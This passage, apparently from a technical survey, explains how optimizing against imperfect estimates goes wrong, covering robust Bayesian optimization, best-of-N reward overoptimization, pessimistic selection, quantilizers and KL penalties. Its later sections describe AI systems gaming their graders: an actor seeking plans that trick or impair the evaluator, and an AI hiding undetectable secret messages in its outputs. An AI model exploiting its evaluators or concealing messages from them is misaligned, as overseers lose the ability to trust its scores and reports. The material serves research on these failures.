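An agent seldom knows how wrong its model is. If it sets ε too low, the intervals may exclude f. If it sets ε too high, it wastes evaluations on poor options. Bogunovic and Krause's second method, *phased GP uncertainty sampling*, does not use ε at all:

1. Begin with all the options and an episode of one evaluation.
2. Throughout the episode, evaluate whichever remaining option has the highest standard deviation.
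3. At the end, compute the means from this episode's results. Discard every option whose upper bound is below the highest lower bound.
4. Double the length of the episode, start again with a fresh surrogate, and return to step 2.

Step 3 uses the ordinary intervals, with no allowance for misspecification. The standard deviation does not depend on the results, which helps because errors in the estimates then cannot influence which options the agent evaluates during an episode. The agent therefore also evaluates options that it underrates.

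The agent may still discard the best option in step 3. Bogunovic and Krause prove that it then keeps another option whose value under f is at most 2ε√((2 + 1/λ)γ) lower. With ε at 0.01, γ at 25 and λ at 1, that is about 0.17. Because the episodes double in length, 10,000 rounds contain only 14 episodes, which limits how often such losses can occur. The bound on cumulative regret is the same as for the enlarged rule, apart from logarithmic factors. If the model is right, the agent gets the ordinary guarantee.

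This method needs a fixed set of options because the agent permanently discards some of them. When the available options change from round to round, Bogunovic and Krause run several copies of the enlarged rule with different guesses for ε. They drop any copy whose rewards fall too far below what its guarantee implies. For 10,000 rounds and a γ of 25, three copies are enough, with guesses of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05.

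### Errors that shrink near the best option

A single ε treats an error at a terrible option as seriously as an error at the best one. Liu, Yin and Wang (2023), in *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability*, instead let the permitted error depend on how far an option falls short of the best. Under their condition, *gap-adjusted misspecification*, the model can represent some f for which

|f(x) − V(x)| ≤ ρ × (V(best) − V(x))

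at every option x, where ρ is less than 1.

Suppose the best option is worth 10 and ρ is 0.7. Then f must be 10 for the best option, but it can be anywhere from 8.3 to 9.7 for an option worth 9, and anywhere from −7 to 7 for an option worth 0. A uniform bound on this model's error could require an ε of 7, which would guarantee almost nothing. Yet the best option always scores highest under f, because no inferior option can reach 10.

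Under this condition, regret per round can approach zero even though the model is wrong. If the agent's choice has a regret of r, the model's error accounts for at most ρr of it. The rest is the difference under f between the best option and the chosen one. So r is at most that difference divided by 1 − ρ, and it shrinks as the agent learns f. Liu, Yin and Wang prove that unmodified LinUCB, the counterpart of GP-UCB for linear models, achieves cumulative regret of about √T over T rounds.

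However, the theorem allows only a very small ρ. The limit is proportional to 1/√(ln T) and is also divided by 8d, where d is the number of features. With ten features, and with the features, weights and noise all of size about 1, ρ would have to be below roughly 0.002 for a run of a trillion rounds. Liu, Yin and Wang conclude that LinUCB can tolerate a constant level of misspecification in most practical cases, since 1/√(ln T) is still 0.19 after a trillion rounds, but that figure doesn't include the division by 8d.

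*No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) raises the limit to 1/(16√d), or about 0.02 with ten features, regardless of the number of rounds, using a method that discards options in phases. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (2024) also reaches a limit of order 1/√d by eliminating options. All these results are for linear models, and an agent cannot check the condition in advance without knowing which option is best.

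### Misspecification in experiments

Some wrong models do little harm in practice. *Regret-Based (ε,δ)-optimal Stopping Criteria for Bayesian Optimization* (2026) tested a rule that stops the search once the upper bounds suggest little improvement is left. When the surrogate assumed the wrong degree of smoothness, the rule still, in all 200 runs, found an option within its tolerance of the best, and it saved 22% to 56% of the evaluations. Another rule failed in 2 or 3 of every 50 runs.

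Optimization suffers more when the model is cruder. *ORTHOBO* (2026) compared several methods on four test functions using a linear kernel, which can represent only straight-line relationships. On one function, only the paper's own method made clear progress. The paper also tested a milder error, using a kernel that assumes V varies equally fast in every direction. With that kernel, its method was competitive on all the functions but not always the best.

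A surrogate can also become overconfident because of where the agent evaluates. Li and Luo (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Optimization via Tempered Posteriors*, point out that an agent tends to concentrate its evaluations near the best option found so far. The surrogate's uncertainty is therefore lowest in the region that determines the next choice, and if the model is wrong there, its intervals are too narrow. Li and Luo reduce the influence of each evaluation by raising its likelihood to a power α between 0 and 1. With normal noise, this is the same as dividing the noise variance by α.

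They illustrate the effect on a function with two equal peaks of about 0.93 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The agent picks the option most likely to improve on its current best by a small margin, a rule that explores less than GP-UCB. By round 10, the agent with α at 0.1 had sampled near a peak and recorded 0.968, which is above the function's true maximum because noise raised the reading. With α at 0.5 or 1, the best recorded value was about 0.82. This was one run on a function chosen to show the problem, so it does not indicate how often the method helps.

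Tempering also differs from Bogunovic and Krause's remedy as evaluations accumulate. An α of 0.1 makes the intervals at heavily evaluated options about three times as wide, but they still shrink toward zero, whereas the margin for ε does not. If the model has a persistent error, a fixed α therefore only postpones overconfidence. Li and Luo's practical version lowers α whenever prediction errors are larger than the surrogate's uncertainty implies and raises it again as the predictions improve. They prove regret bounds for a fixed α, but not for this adaptive version.

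## Pessimism and limited search when no check is available

Some agents have to commit to an option without checking it. A laboratory may have the money to synthesize only one protein, and a chatbot has to send its answer before anyone can say whether it is right. Such an agent can score its options cautiously or limit how hard it searches.

For the cautious approach, suppose the agent has a lower bound L, a score that never exceeds V at any option. Let A be the option with the highest L and B the truly best one. Then

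V(A) ≥ L(A) ≥ L(B).

The agent therefore gets at least the score it saw, and its regret, V(B) − V(A), is at most V(B) − L(B). This bound depends only on the gap at the best option, B, so L can be far too low everywhere else without weakening it. With an ordinary estimate, a single overrated option can ruin the choice.

A wider search cannot lower the highest L, so the value the agent is sure of never falls, but the value it actually gets can. For example, if the agent's current choice has a lower bound of 5 and is worth 9, and a wider search finds an option with a lower bound of 6 that is worth 6, the agent switches and loses 3.

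In the halting example, counting every unfinished program as zero gives such a bound. The table compares this rule with the earlier one for an agent that examines all eight programs.

| Cut-off n | Average true value, unfinished programs score n | True value, unfinished programs score 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.8 | 1 |
| 10 | 9.0 | 8 |
| 16 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 20 | 0 | 16 |

Drawing more programs also no longer makes the result worse. With a cut-off of 20, an agent that drew three programs at random and kept the top scorer got 5.4 under the old rule, and one that drew all eight got nothing. Under the new rule, they get 13.4 and 16.

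### What pessimism costs

In the first row of the table, the four most valuable programs are still running after five steps, so the pessimistic agent chooses another worth only 1. It loses far more among the five-state Turing machines. If it runs each machine for 4,100 steps and credits only those that halt, its lower bound on every machine's value is correct but almost useless for the best one, which halts after 47,176,870 steps. The agent will therefore choose a machine worth at most 4,100.

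Pessimism can also sacrifice a lot of expected value when the agent knows the odds. Suppose one option is worth exactly 5, and another is equally likely to be worth 0 or 20. The lower bounds are 5 and 0, so the agent takes the first and gives up 5 points of expected value. In Bayesian optimization, an agent would try the second option and learn its value. A pessimistic agent with no check available never tries it, so it can repeat the same mistake indefinitely.

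When errors are random, an agent can build an approximate lower bound by subtracting a margin from each estimate. If every error has the same standard deviation, all the margins are equal and the choice does not change. The margin matters when some estimates are much noisier than others. In the earlier example with five good options and five bad, noisy ones, picking the highest estimate gave an average of about −17. Subtracting two standard deviations from each estimate first raises the average to about 8.4. Unlike shrinkage, this method needs no prior, but the agent must still know how noisy each estimate is.

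A margin of two standard deviations fails for about 2% of options, and a wide search will tend to find the failures. If errors are normal, a margin of about 4.5 standard deviations is enough for all the bounds to hold at once with 95% probability across 1,000 options, and 5.8 is enough for a million. These margins protect the agent from noise, but not from an estimate that is systematically wrong about unfamiliar options, which is the usual difficulty with learned models.

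### Lowering the scores that a search would reach

*Offline model-based optimization* means using a fixed set of past measurements to choose a new design, with no further experiments. The obvious method is to train a neural network as a surrogate that predicts how well a design will perform, then follow its gradient toward designs with higher predictions. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, point out that this search is especially likely to end at a design the network overrates when valid designs are a tiny fraction of all possible ones.

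Their remedy is to run the search during training and lower the scores of whatever it finds. From recorded designs, the program climbs the current network for 50 steps. It then trains the network to reduce

½ × (average squared error on recorded designs) + α × (average score of climbed designs − average score of recorded designs).

The term with α lowers the model's scores at the designs the search reaches and raises them at the recorded designs, so that scores don't fall everywhere.

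To see what this does, suppose the network could set the score of each design separately. Let p be a design's share of the recorded data and m its share of the designs that the climb reaches. Minimizing the expression then gives

score = measured value − α(m/p − 1).

The score falls by 2α if the search arrives at a design three times as often as the data contains it, and rises by α/2 if the search arrives half as often. So the score is not a lower bound everywhere. It overrates designs the search tends to leave, where overrating does less harm, and underrates designs the search tends to reach. Where there are no measurements, the formula doesn't limit how far the score can fall, and only the network's tendency to give similar designs similar scores limits the fall.

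After training, the program starts from the best recorded design and climbs for the same 50 steps, which keeps it in the region where training has lowered the scores. Trabucco and colleagues prove, under several assumptions, that the model does not overrate designs near the data. On seven tasks, including the design of proteins, robot shapes and superconducting materials, their method was best on four, and its overall score was 1.16 times that of the best earlier method.

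The main difficulty is choosing α. If it is too small, the model still overrates the designs the search finds, and if it is too large, the search cannot leave the recorded designs. An engineer who cannot run new experiments has no direct way to tell which has happened. Trabucco and colleagues let the program adjust α until the designs the search finds score, on average, at most a fixed amount above the recorded ones. On a normalized scale, this limit is 0.5 for continuous designs and 2.0 for discrete ones. These limits worked across their tasks but may not suit a new problem.

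Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, argue that training a model to predict values is the wrong aim, since only the ranking matters. They prove that the chance of misranking a near-optimal design and a worse one is at most

(4/γ²) × (mean squared error on near-optimal designs + mean squared error on the rest),

where γ is the smallest difference in true value between the two groups. If γ is 0.1 and both errors are 0.001, this allows an 80% chance of misranking, so even a close fit guarantees little. They train on pairs of designs instead and give more weight to data resembling near-optimal designs. This outperformed twenty existing methods.

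Lyu and colleagues also show that when the best designs are far enough from all the data, no offline method, including a pessimistic one, can avoid extrapolating too optimistically. A pessimistic method can stay near the data, but then it will not find those designs.

### Why best-of-N gets worse

Yu and colleagues' experiment, which kept the highest-scoring of up to 512 answers, is an example of *best-of-N sampling*, where N is the number of answers drawn. The standard reference for what goes wrong is a 2023 study by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton. According to *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, they used a "gold standard" reward function in place of V, trained reward models to imitate it, and optimized a language model to score well on the imitations. The gold score rose and then fell. The fall was gentler when the reward model was larger or had more training data. Later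 tests on small open models found the same rise and fall.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain the fall with a short calculation. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on the language model's ordinary answers. With N draws, no answer can become more than N times as likely as it was with one. The mean squared error on the chosen answer is therefore at most Nε², and the average error is at most ε√N. A small N keeps the agent near answers that the reward model scores well on average, but it may not include a good one. The bound on regret reflects both effects. Leaving out constants, with rewards between 0 and 1, it is

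C ln(1/ε)/N + ε√N.

C measures *coverage*, or how rare good answers are. If one answer in 50 is right and any right answer will do, C is 50.

Suppose 2% of a model's answers are right and worth 1, and the rest are worth 0. The reward model scores every answer correctly except for one in 10,000, which is wrong but gets a score of 2.

| Answers drawn | Chance of returning a right answer |
|---|---|
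| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 100 | 86% |
| 263 | 97% |
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 37% |
| 100,000 | Almost 0 |

An agent that knew these proportions would stop at 263. Huang and colleagues note that in practice it may be impossible to know where the decline begins, especially since the point can differ between questions.

### Pessimistic selection

Huang and colleagues separate the number of draws from the caution of the choice. Their algorithm does not always return the top scorer. It aims to return each answer y with probability

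(ordinary probability of y) × max(0, (score of y − λ)/β).

The user chooses β, and the algorithm calculates λ so that the probabilities add up to 1. The resulting probabilities are the best trade-off between a high average score and a penalty on the squared change in each answer's probability. An answer's probability grows only in proportion to how far its score is above λ, so one enormous score cannot dominate unless β is very small.

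In practice, the algorithm draws N answers to estimate λ. It then goes through answers one at a time, accepting each with a probability proportional to its factor in the formula, and returns the first one it accepts. In the invented example, this takes about 150 draws on average when β is 0.01. The choice of β has a large effect:

| β | Right answer | Overrated wrong answer | Other wrong answer |
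|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22% | 0.2% | 78% |
| 0.01 | 98.5% | 1.5% | 0% |
| 0.001 | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.0001 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

With β at 0.01, drawing a million answers is as safe as drawing a thousand, because more draws only bring the algorithm closer to these percentages. Huang and colleagues prove that, for any fixed β, regret stays below a fixed bound no matter how large N is. Results can still get worse as N grows if they started better than the bound. With β set to ε/√C, the bound is proportional to ε√C, and no method can guarantee regret below a quarter of that in every case. The best general guarantee for best-of-N shrinks only as fast as ε^(2/3), which is ten times larger than ε when ε is 0.001.

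The formula gives a β of about 0.003 in the example, which yields a right answer 96% of the time. But using it requires knowing how wrong the reward model is and how rare good answers are. An agent that knew both could also have chosen a reasonable N.

The measured gains are smaller than the theory might suggest. Huang and colleagues had a small language model, Phi-3-Mini, answer the GSM8K questions. They compared best-of-N at 8,192 answers with their algorithm at its best β. These are the percentage gains in accuracy over the language model alone, with the reward models in order of size:

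| Reward model | Best-of-N | Pessimistic selection |
|---|---|---|
| OASST | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-RM | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| Armo-RM | +13.1 | +12.4 |

Across these and two other sets of questions, the pessimistic algorithm had the higher average in eight of twelve comparisons, but many of the differences were within the margin of error. The comparisons also favored it, because Huang and colleagues tuned β but not N. They suggest that a well-chosen N is already nearly optimal for right-or-wrong questions. In the invented example, too, the best N gives 97% and the best β only 99%. The algorithm's practical benefit is that it protects against a badly chosen N when the reward model is poor.

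Yu and colleagues consider this algorithm too conservative, because it holds back all unusual answers alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them. Their alternative, *caution*, gives each answer its own penalty. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. The small network does this badly on answers unlike those it was trained on, so its error serves as a measure of unfamiliarity. The program then picks the answer with the highest value of

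score − λ × (small network's squared error).

The table gives accuracy when the program chose from 512 answers. The small network had been trained only on GSM8K.

| Questions | Score alone | Score with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

A penalty can limit the damage from a bad estimate, but it does not add the information that the estimate lacks. On GSM8K, the penalty gave better results than the reward model alone did at any number of answers, though accuracy still fell 1.5 points from its peak. On the two harder sets, the program did best when it ignored the reward model and picked the most typical answer. A plain search that stopped at the right number of answers would also have beaten the combined score at 512 answers on those sets, with accuracies of 11.5% and 17.3%.

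The penalty is not a proven lower bound either, and it depends on the small network being accurate on familiar answers but less accurate on unfamiliar ones. Larger networks reproduced the representations with about half the error but gave slightly worse choices, because they also did well on unfamiliar answers. Part of the gain may come simply from penalizing answers in the wrong format. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th, but that answer also ignored the required format, which by itself would make it look unfamiliar.

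### Quantilizers

An agent can also leave the estimate as it is and search less. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described one such agent, the *quantilizer*, in a paper that MIRI announced in *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a human operator might take. It ranks the actions by U and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their original probabilities. It imitates the operator when q is 1 and becomes an ordinary maximizer as q approaches 0.

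The top share has a total probability of q under the base distribution, so the quantilizer makes each action in it 1/q times as likely, and makes every other action impossible. If an action has some hidden cost that is never negative, then

average cost of the quantilizer ≤ (average cost of the base distribution)/q.

This holds for any cost, however it relates to U. Suppose one operator action in 100,000 causes a disaster. With q at 0.01, the quantilizer's chance of causing one is at most 1 in 1,000. A maximizer would be certain to cause one if the disastrous action had the highest estimate. Demski and Garrabrant compare quantilizing to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The agent is very likely to be safe, even though it cannot verify that any particular apple is good.

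Quantilizing can help a lot when bad options are rare. In the list of a million options where one worthless option had the top estimate, a maximizer gets nothing. A quantilizer with q = 0.001 picks from the top 1,000 and gets 0.9985 on average. Best-of-N satisfies the same bound on expected harm, with N in place of 1/q, which is why a moderate N is fairly safe but a huge one is not.

The usefulness of the bound depends on the base distribution. Demski and Garrabrant ask where a "trusted" distribution would come from. It must rarely include disasters, yet include good actions often enough to be worth selecting from. These requirements conflict when the agent needs an exceptional action. To find an action that the operator would take once in a billion tries, q has to be about one in a billion, and the bound then allows a billion times the harm expected from the operator.

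Repeated decisions weaken the bound quickly. An agent that quantilizes each of ten successive actions with q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence 10¹⁰ times as likely as the operator would. Quantilizing whole plans avoids this but requires a base distribution over plans.

Someone also has to choose q. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies a quantilizing agent whose threshold is a fixed parameter, and leaves open when the agent could set it for itself. The LessWrong entry *Quantilization* describes the idea as more of a theoretical tool than a design anyone could build.

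### Stopping before the true value can fall

Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for when to stop optimizing in the paper behind the blog post discussed earlier. They wrote about rewards that misstate the goal, but the same geometry applies when the rewards are estimates. A policy's value is the sum of the rewards, each weighted by how often the policy collects it. The estimate and the true goal therefore each have a fixed direction, in the space of these frequencies, along which they increase fastest. Let θ be the angle between these two directions.

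At first, the search can move straight in the direction that raises the estimate. If θ is below 90°, this raises the true value too. But frequencies cannot be negative or add up to more than the available time, so the search eventually reaches a boundary and must turn to follow it. If it then moves at an angle φ to the estimate's direction, its angle to the true direction is at most φ + θ, so the true value is sure to rise as long as φ + θ is below 90°. The agent can measure φ because the estimate now rises at cos φ times its original rate. It should therefore stop when that rate falls below sin θ times the original.

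If θ is 30°, the agent stops once the estimate rises at less than half its original rate. Following a boundary at 45° gives 71% of that rate, so the agent continues. Following one at 70° gives 34%, and the agent stops because the true value would be falling in the worst case.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small simulated worlds, such as grids and trees, with randomly generated rewards. Without the rule, the true value rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. With the correct θ, the rule prevented every such fall. But it also stopped many searches that would have kept improving, because it stops as soon as any true goal within the angle θ could get worse, even if nearly all the others would get better. The average loss of reward was between 10% and 44%, depending on the type and size of the world. Since about four in five experiments had no fall to prevent, this loss is hard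 to justify unless a fall would be very serious.

The agent also has to know θ or an upper limit on it. If its limit is too low, it may continue into the decline and do as badly as an agent with no rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from resource-intensive true evaluations, or from the learning method and the amount of data. Without true evaluations, only the second approach is available, and it is much less direct.

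### Penalties for departing from the original model

Developers who train a language model on a reward model's scores usually subtract a penalty for changing the language model too much. The common measure of change is the *KL divergence*. It is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer has become. The training maximizes

average score − β × KL divergence.

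Kwa and colleagues prove that keeping a model close to the original, in the hope that the reward model can judge its answers, can fail completely when scores have a heavy tail. For any average score, however high, and any KL divergence from the original above zero, however small, some policy achieves that score within that divergence. The policy produces answers with huge scores a tiny share of the time and leaves the probabilities of other answers almost unchanged.

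Consider the heavy-tailed errors from earlier, whose size exceeds x with probability 1/x². Suppose a policy makes answers with errors above some threshold more common, which raises the average error by 10.

| Error threshold | Share of answers above it | Increase in average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 10 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 10 | 0.04 |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 10 | 0.005 |

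The divergence shrinks because the share of changed answers falls faster than the logarithm grows. If errors are independent of true value, none of the increase in score is true improvement. With normal errors of standard deviation 1, the same increase would require a divergence of at least 50, so a penalty would prevent it. Kwa and colleagues prove that if true values and errors are independent and light-tailed, and true values have no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

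These results show that a bad policy exists, but training may not find it. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely increase both the score and the divergence. They also tested whether the reward model Starling could be exploited this way by searching for strings of text that it scored highly. A policy that output the best string they found 1% of the time would have a divergence of about 13 and gain less than 0.03 in average score, so the heavy-tailed failure is not a practical danger for that model unless a stronger search finds much higher scores.

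A developer can rule it out by capping the score, but the cap distorts the objective if the true goal has a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would ignore very large gains and losses if its rewards were capped.

A KL penalty can fail even when errors have light tails, because the errors may depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues think this dependence explains the decline that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured. The invented best-of-N example has only three possible scores, so it has no heavy tail, but an agent that uses a KL penalty still returns a right answer at most 50% of the time, whatever β is. With Huang and colleagues' penalty, it returns one 99% of the time. The KL penalty multiplies an answer's probability by e^(score/β). By the time this has made right answers common, the probability of the overrated wrong answers has been multiplied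 by the same factor twice.

### A limit on optimization

Maier and colleagues argue for limiting the optimization of general-purpose AI systems as a matter of principle. Strong optimization can turn harmful if the gap between the target and the real goal has a heavier tail than the goal itself. Nobody can measure that tail when the goal cannot be written down, so nobody can predict where the harm begins. They conclude that developers should stop training early enough to leave a safety margin, or restrict a model's capacity so that it cannot be optimized past a certain point.

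The argument is weaker when the goal is right and only the estimate is wrong. A developer who can evaluate the true objective even a few times can look for the decline instead of guessing. Maier and colleagues also call severe failure a plausible default, based on theorems about particular families of distributions. Karwowski and colleagues found a decline in only about a fifth of cases, although their small environments with random rewards are not good evidence about general-purpose AI in either direction.

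Where no check is possible, the argument is stronger, but it does not determine what the limit should be. Without knowing where optimization becomes harmful, nobody can tell whether a given limit falls short of that point. In the invented best-of-N example, a limit of 10 answers gives up most of the available benefit, and a limit of 10,000 is far past the harmful point. Restricting capacity also increases the model's approximation error.

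## Whether an agent would exploit its own estimates

Some researchers have proposed giving an AI a goal that no computer could finish evaluating for even one option, so the agent would always have to act on estimates. The proposals assume that a capable agent would estimate well. Researchers disagree about whether an agent that searches hard for options with high estimates would exploit errors in those estimates or would recognize and avoid them.

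### Goals that nobody can calculate

*Indirect decision theory* starts from a person who has preferences about possible worlds but cannot write them down. That person can still define the value of a world w as

V(w) = how good I would judge w to be after an idealized process of reflection.

An AI with this goal would take the action with the highest expected V. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the general approach *indirect normativity*, because people specify how to work out what is good instead of stating it directly.

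*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) made the idea precise. It defines V as the number that a simulated person outputs after thinking for an enormous amount of time with a powerful computer. The AI tries to make V high. Christiano did not consider this an adequate way to control AI, but thought it was the first precise goal that would not obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

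Leake and Persson, of the research group Orthogonal, formalized a later proposal called QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval). It defines the goal in four steps:

1. Consider every universe that a computer could simulate, giving simpler ones more weight, and find the computers in them that hold a particular file, the question.
2. Replace that file with a different question of the same length, such as a request for a good way to score actions.
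3. Work out what answer would then appear later in the same universe.
4. Read the answer as a mathematical rule for scoring the AI's possible actions, and combine the rules from all the matching places.

To pick out the right universe, the definition also uses large identifying files, which might include the AI's code and a copy of Wikipedia. No computer could run the whole procedure, but the AI only has to guess which action would score highest. Genuine answers carry a signature that the AI must be unable to compute by any method, so that the procedure has to find answers in the simulated universe instead of generating them.

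*The formal goal is a pointer* (2024) defends QACI against the complaint that nobody can compute it. The post argues that a sufficiently capable AI would understand human values anyway and would soon realize that QACI's definition mostly amounts to them. Christiano made a similar point in an online discussion of indirect normativity, arguing that if people can reason about what the simulated person would conclude, an AI as smart as people can too. People do reason about calculations they cannot run. For example, they can reasonably estimate that about a tenth of the first 10¹⁰⁰ digits of pi are sevens, even though nobody will ever list those digits.

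A reader of *The formal goal is a pointer* asked what would prevent a catastrophic mistake while the AI was still working out what its goal meant. The author suggested adapting a principle of avoiding harm but did not say how it would work. The author also expected an AI to make fewer such mistakes than people, who evolved to be overconfident, but was only 60% sure.

Christiano later acknowledged a similar worry, that an AI capable of gaining power might be unable to reason about such an abstract definition. A newer version of the proposal builds the goal from questions that should be easier, such as what people living in the real world under the AI's protection would want for their own future.

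Another critic told Christiano that exactly predicting very long deliberation may be infeasible, and that it is hard to say what counts as a valid approximation without specifying the goal in some other way. Christiano replied that the agent could simply maximize the expected value of V, given its uncertainty about V.

This reply covers how the agent should use its probabilities, but not which probabilities are good ones. Suppose two agents have the same definition of V and are considering the same action. One thinks it has a 90% chance of being worth 10 and a 10% chance of being worth −100, so it expects −1. The other puts the chances at 99% and 1%, so it expects 8.9. If doing nothing is worth zero, the first agent will do nothing and the second will act. Neither can run the calculation that defines V, so neither will see a result that shows which was right.

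### Expectations without a computable utility function

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Abram Demski argues that an agent can rely on expectations about particular events and a way to update them as it learns more. It does not need a function that computes the value of a complete world.

In Demski's example, the world is worth 10 if an agent ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. A program that tried to compute this value from an endless record of the agent's days would return 10 as soon as it found a press, but would search forever if there was none. So the value is uncomputable, although the preference is easy to understand.

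The agent can still have an expectation. Suppose it starts with a probability of 1/2 that it will never press the button, 1/4 that it will press it on the first day, 1/8 on the second, and so on. Its expected value is then zero. After n days without a press, the probability that it ever will is 1/(2ⁿ + 1), so its expected value is

20/(2ⁿ + 1) − 10,

which is −3.3 after one day and −9.4 after five. These expectations are *coherent*. In this example, that means today's expectation equals the average of tomorrow's possible expectations, weighted by their probabilities. On the first day, a 1/4 chance of 10 and a 3/4 chance of −3.3 average out to zero. An agent with these expectations would press the button immediately, because that guarantees 10.

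Whether an agent can compute such expectations depends on its beliefs. A reviewer of Demski's post imagined that someone picks a random computer program on the first day, and that the button goes down on day n if the program halts after n steps. Anyone can simulate these days one at a time. But the probability that the button ever goes down is the probability that a random program halts, known as Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute. An agent with these beliefs would have to estimate its own expectations. The reviewer also doubted that anyone needs uncomputable goals.

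Coherent expectations can also be wrong. Demski favors *logical induction*, in which an agent assigns probabilities to mathematical claims, including claims about its own behavior, and keeps revising them so that nobody can easily make money by betting against it. This does not guarantee correct beliefs about whether a program halts. If waiting had some benefit, the agent could put off pressing the button forever while always believing that it would eventually press it. The evidence would never prove this belief wrong on any given day, just as running a program for any number of steps cannot prove that it will run forever. Demski regards this as a safety problem and asks how people could give such an agent useful feedback.

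### Checking one estimate with another

An agent that cannot measure V may still be able to check a cheap estimate, U₁, against a more expensive one, U₂. The error of the cheap estimate at an option x splits into two parts:

U₁(x) − V(x) = [U₁(x) − U₂(x)] + [U₂(x) − V(x)].

The agent can measure only the first part. If it runs the trust-region algorithm with U₂ in place of V, it will reject every step that lowers U₂, but V can fall while U₂ rises.

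The check works well when the expensive estimate is more accurate and the two sets of errors are independent. Suppose 1,000 options are all worth zero, and the errors are normal, with a standard deviation of 10 for the cheap estimate and 1 for the expensive one. An agent that uses only the cheap estimate will overrate its choice by 32.4 on average. If it picks the ten options with the highest cheap estimates and then chooses among them with the expensive one, it will overrate its choice by only 1.5. Applying the expensive estimate to all 1,000 options would raise this to 3.2, because a wider search selects more strongly for the remaining errors. (If the options differed in value, though, a list of ten might leave out the best one.)

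A check that uses more computation can also make the choice worse. In the example with eight programs, an agent that picked at random from the top scorers after five steps got 8.8 on average. Suppose it now checks those top scorers by running them for 20 steps. The two programs that never halt get the highest score, so the agent picks one of them and gets nothing. No program scores lower in the check than before, so an agent looking for drops in score would find no problem. The extra computation helps only if the new estimate does not overrate the cases it cannot settle.

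Developers can also test an estimate on problems whose answers they already know. Factoring a very large number is hard, but anyone who multiplies two large primes knows the factors of the product. The critic who questioned Christiano about approximations proposed something similar for human values. Developers would create many artificial agents with known goals, train a system to infer those goals from the agents' behavior, and then apply the system to people.

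Christiano doubted that the artificial agents could be realistic enough. People can do things the artificial agents cannot, such as solving Sudoku puzzles, so the system might treat people differently from its training examples. An artificial agent would need most human abilities to pass for a person. He expected developers to build powerful AI, and to need a safe goal for it, before they could simulate anything that close to a human.

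The same difficulty arises in mathematics. The critic pointed out that people learn to judge how likely a mathematical claim is to be true from examples that someone has proved or refuted, and most of these have short proofs. Their judgment may be poor for claims whose shortest proofs are very long.

Jessica Taylor, who proposed quantilizers, has argued for basing goals on short-term predictions of what people would do. An AI that has several ways of predicting people can compare them with people's real behavior and discard the bad ones, but it has no comparable way to test whether its concept of a paperclip is right. However, an accurate prediction of what someone will say after an hour's thought is only weak evidence about what they would conclude after a thousand years.

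Some errors are very hard to find by examining only the option. Christiano imagined someone who strongly dislikes outputs containing a secret message. An AI that hides a message in every output deserves a low score, but if it hides the messages well, an evaluator cannot distinguish them from random data. More computation would help only if it were enough to break the code. The evaluator would do better to look at how the AI produced the output.

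### Turner and Baker's argument

In 2022, Alex Turner and Garrett Baker argued that designers should not build agents that aim at high evaluations. They consider a system with an *actor*, which proposes plans, and a *grader*, which scores them. The designer wants diamonds, so the grader estimates how many diamonds each plan would produce. If the actor aims only for a high score, it will look for the plan the grader rates highest, whether or not that plan produces diamonds. A plan that tricks the grader into returning an enormous number would achieve that aim.

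The actor can exploit the grader without tampering with a physical machine, because the grader can be a mathematical function inside the agent that predicts each plan's results from the agent's own beliefs. In one of Turner and Baker's examples, the grader is a group of simulated people who spend 5,000 years considering how many diamonds a plan would produce. Among all possible plans, there is probably one that would impair their thinking and make them stop early and report a huge number.

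Turner and Baker describe this as the optimizer's curse at maximum strength, because an agent that considers every possible plan selects for the largest errors. Choosing a simpler goal does not help, because a grader for planting flowers can misjudge strange plans just as a grader for human values can. They conclude that the problem comes from this agent design, not from the difficulty of the goal. They also consider the design wasteful, since one part of the system works to find plans that another part will misjudge, while that other part has to work to avoid misjudging them.

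Turner was about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that can withstand an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter. Turner did accept that a grader cannot be fooled if it approves only one plan, such as sitting on a chair and chewing gum in a particular way. But the designer then has to know the plan in advance, so the agent contributes nothing.

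Turner and Baker illustrate the alternative with two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One child cares about working hard, while the other cares only about doing what the mother would evaluate as working hard, and chooses plans by consulting a mental model of her. They behave alike at first, but then the second child notices that the mother has a crush on the gym teacher and that plans involving the gym teacher get slightly higher ratings. A much smarter version of this child discovers that a strange set of scribbles on a blackboard makes the model of the mother return a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. The first child has no reason to look for such scribbles.

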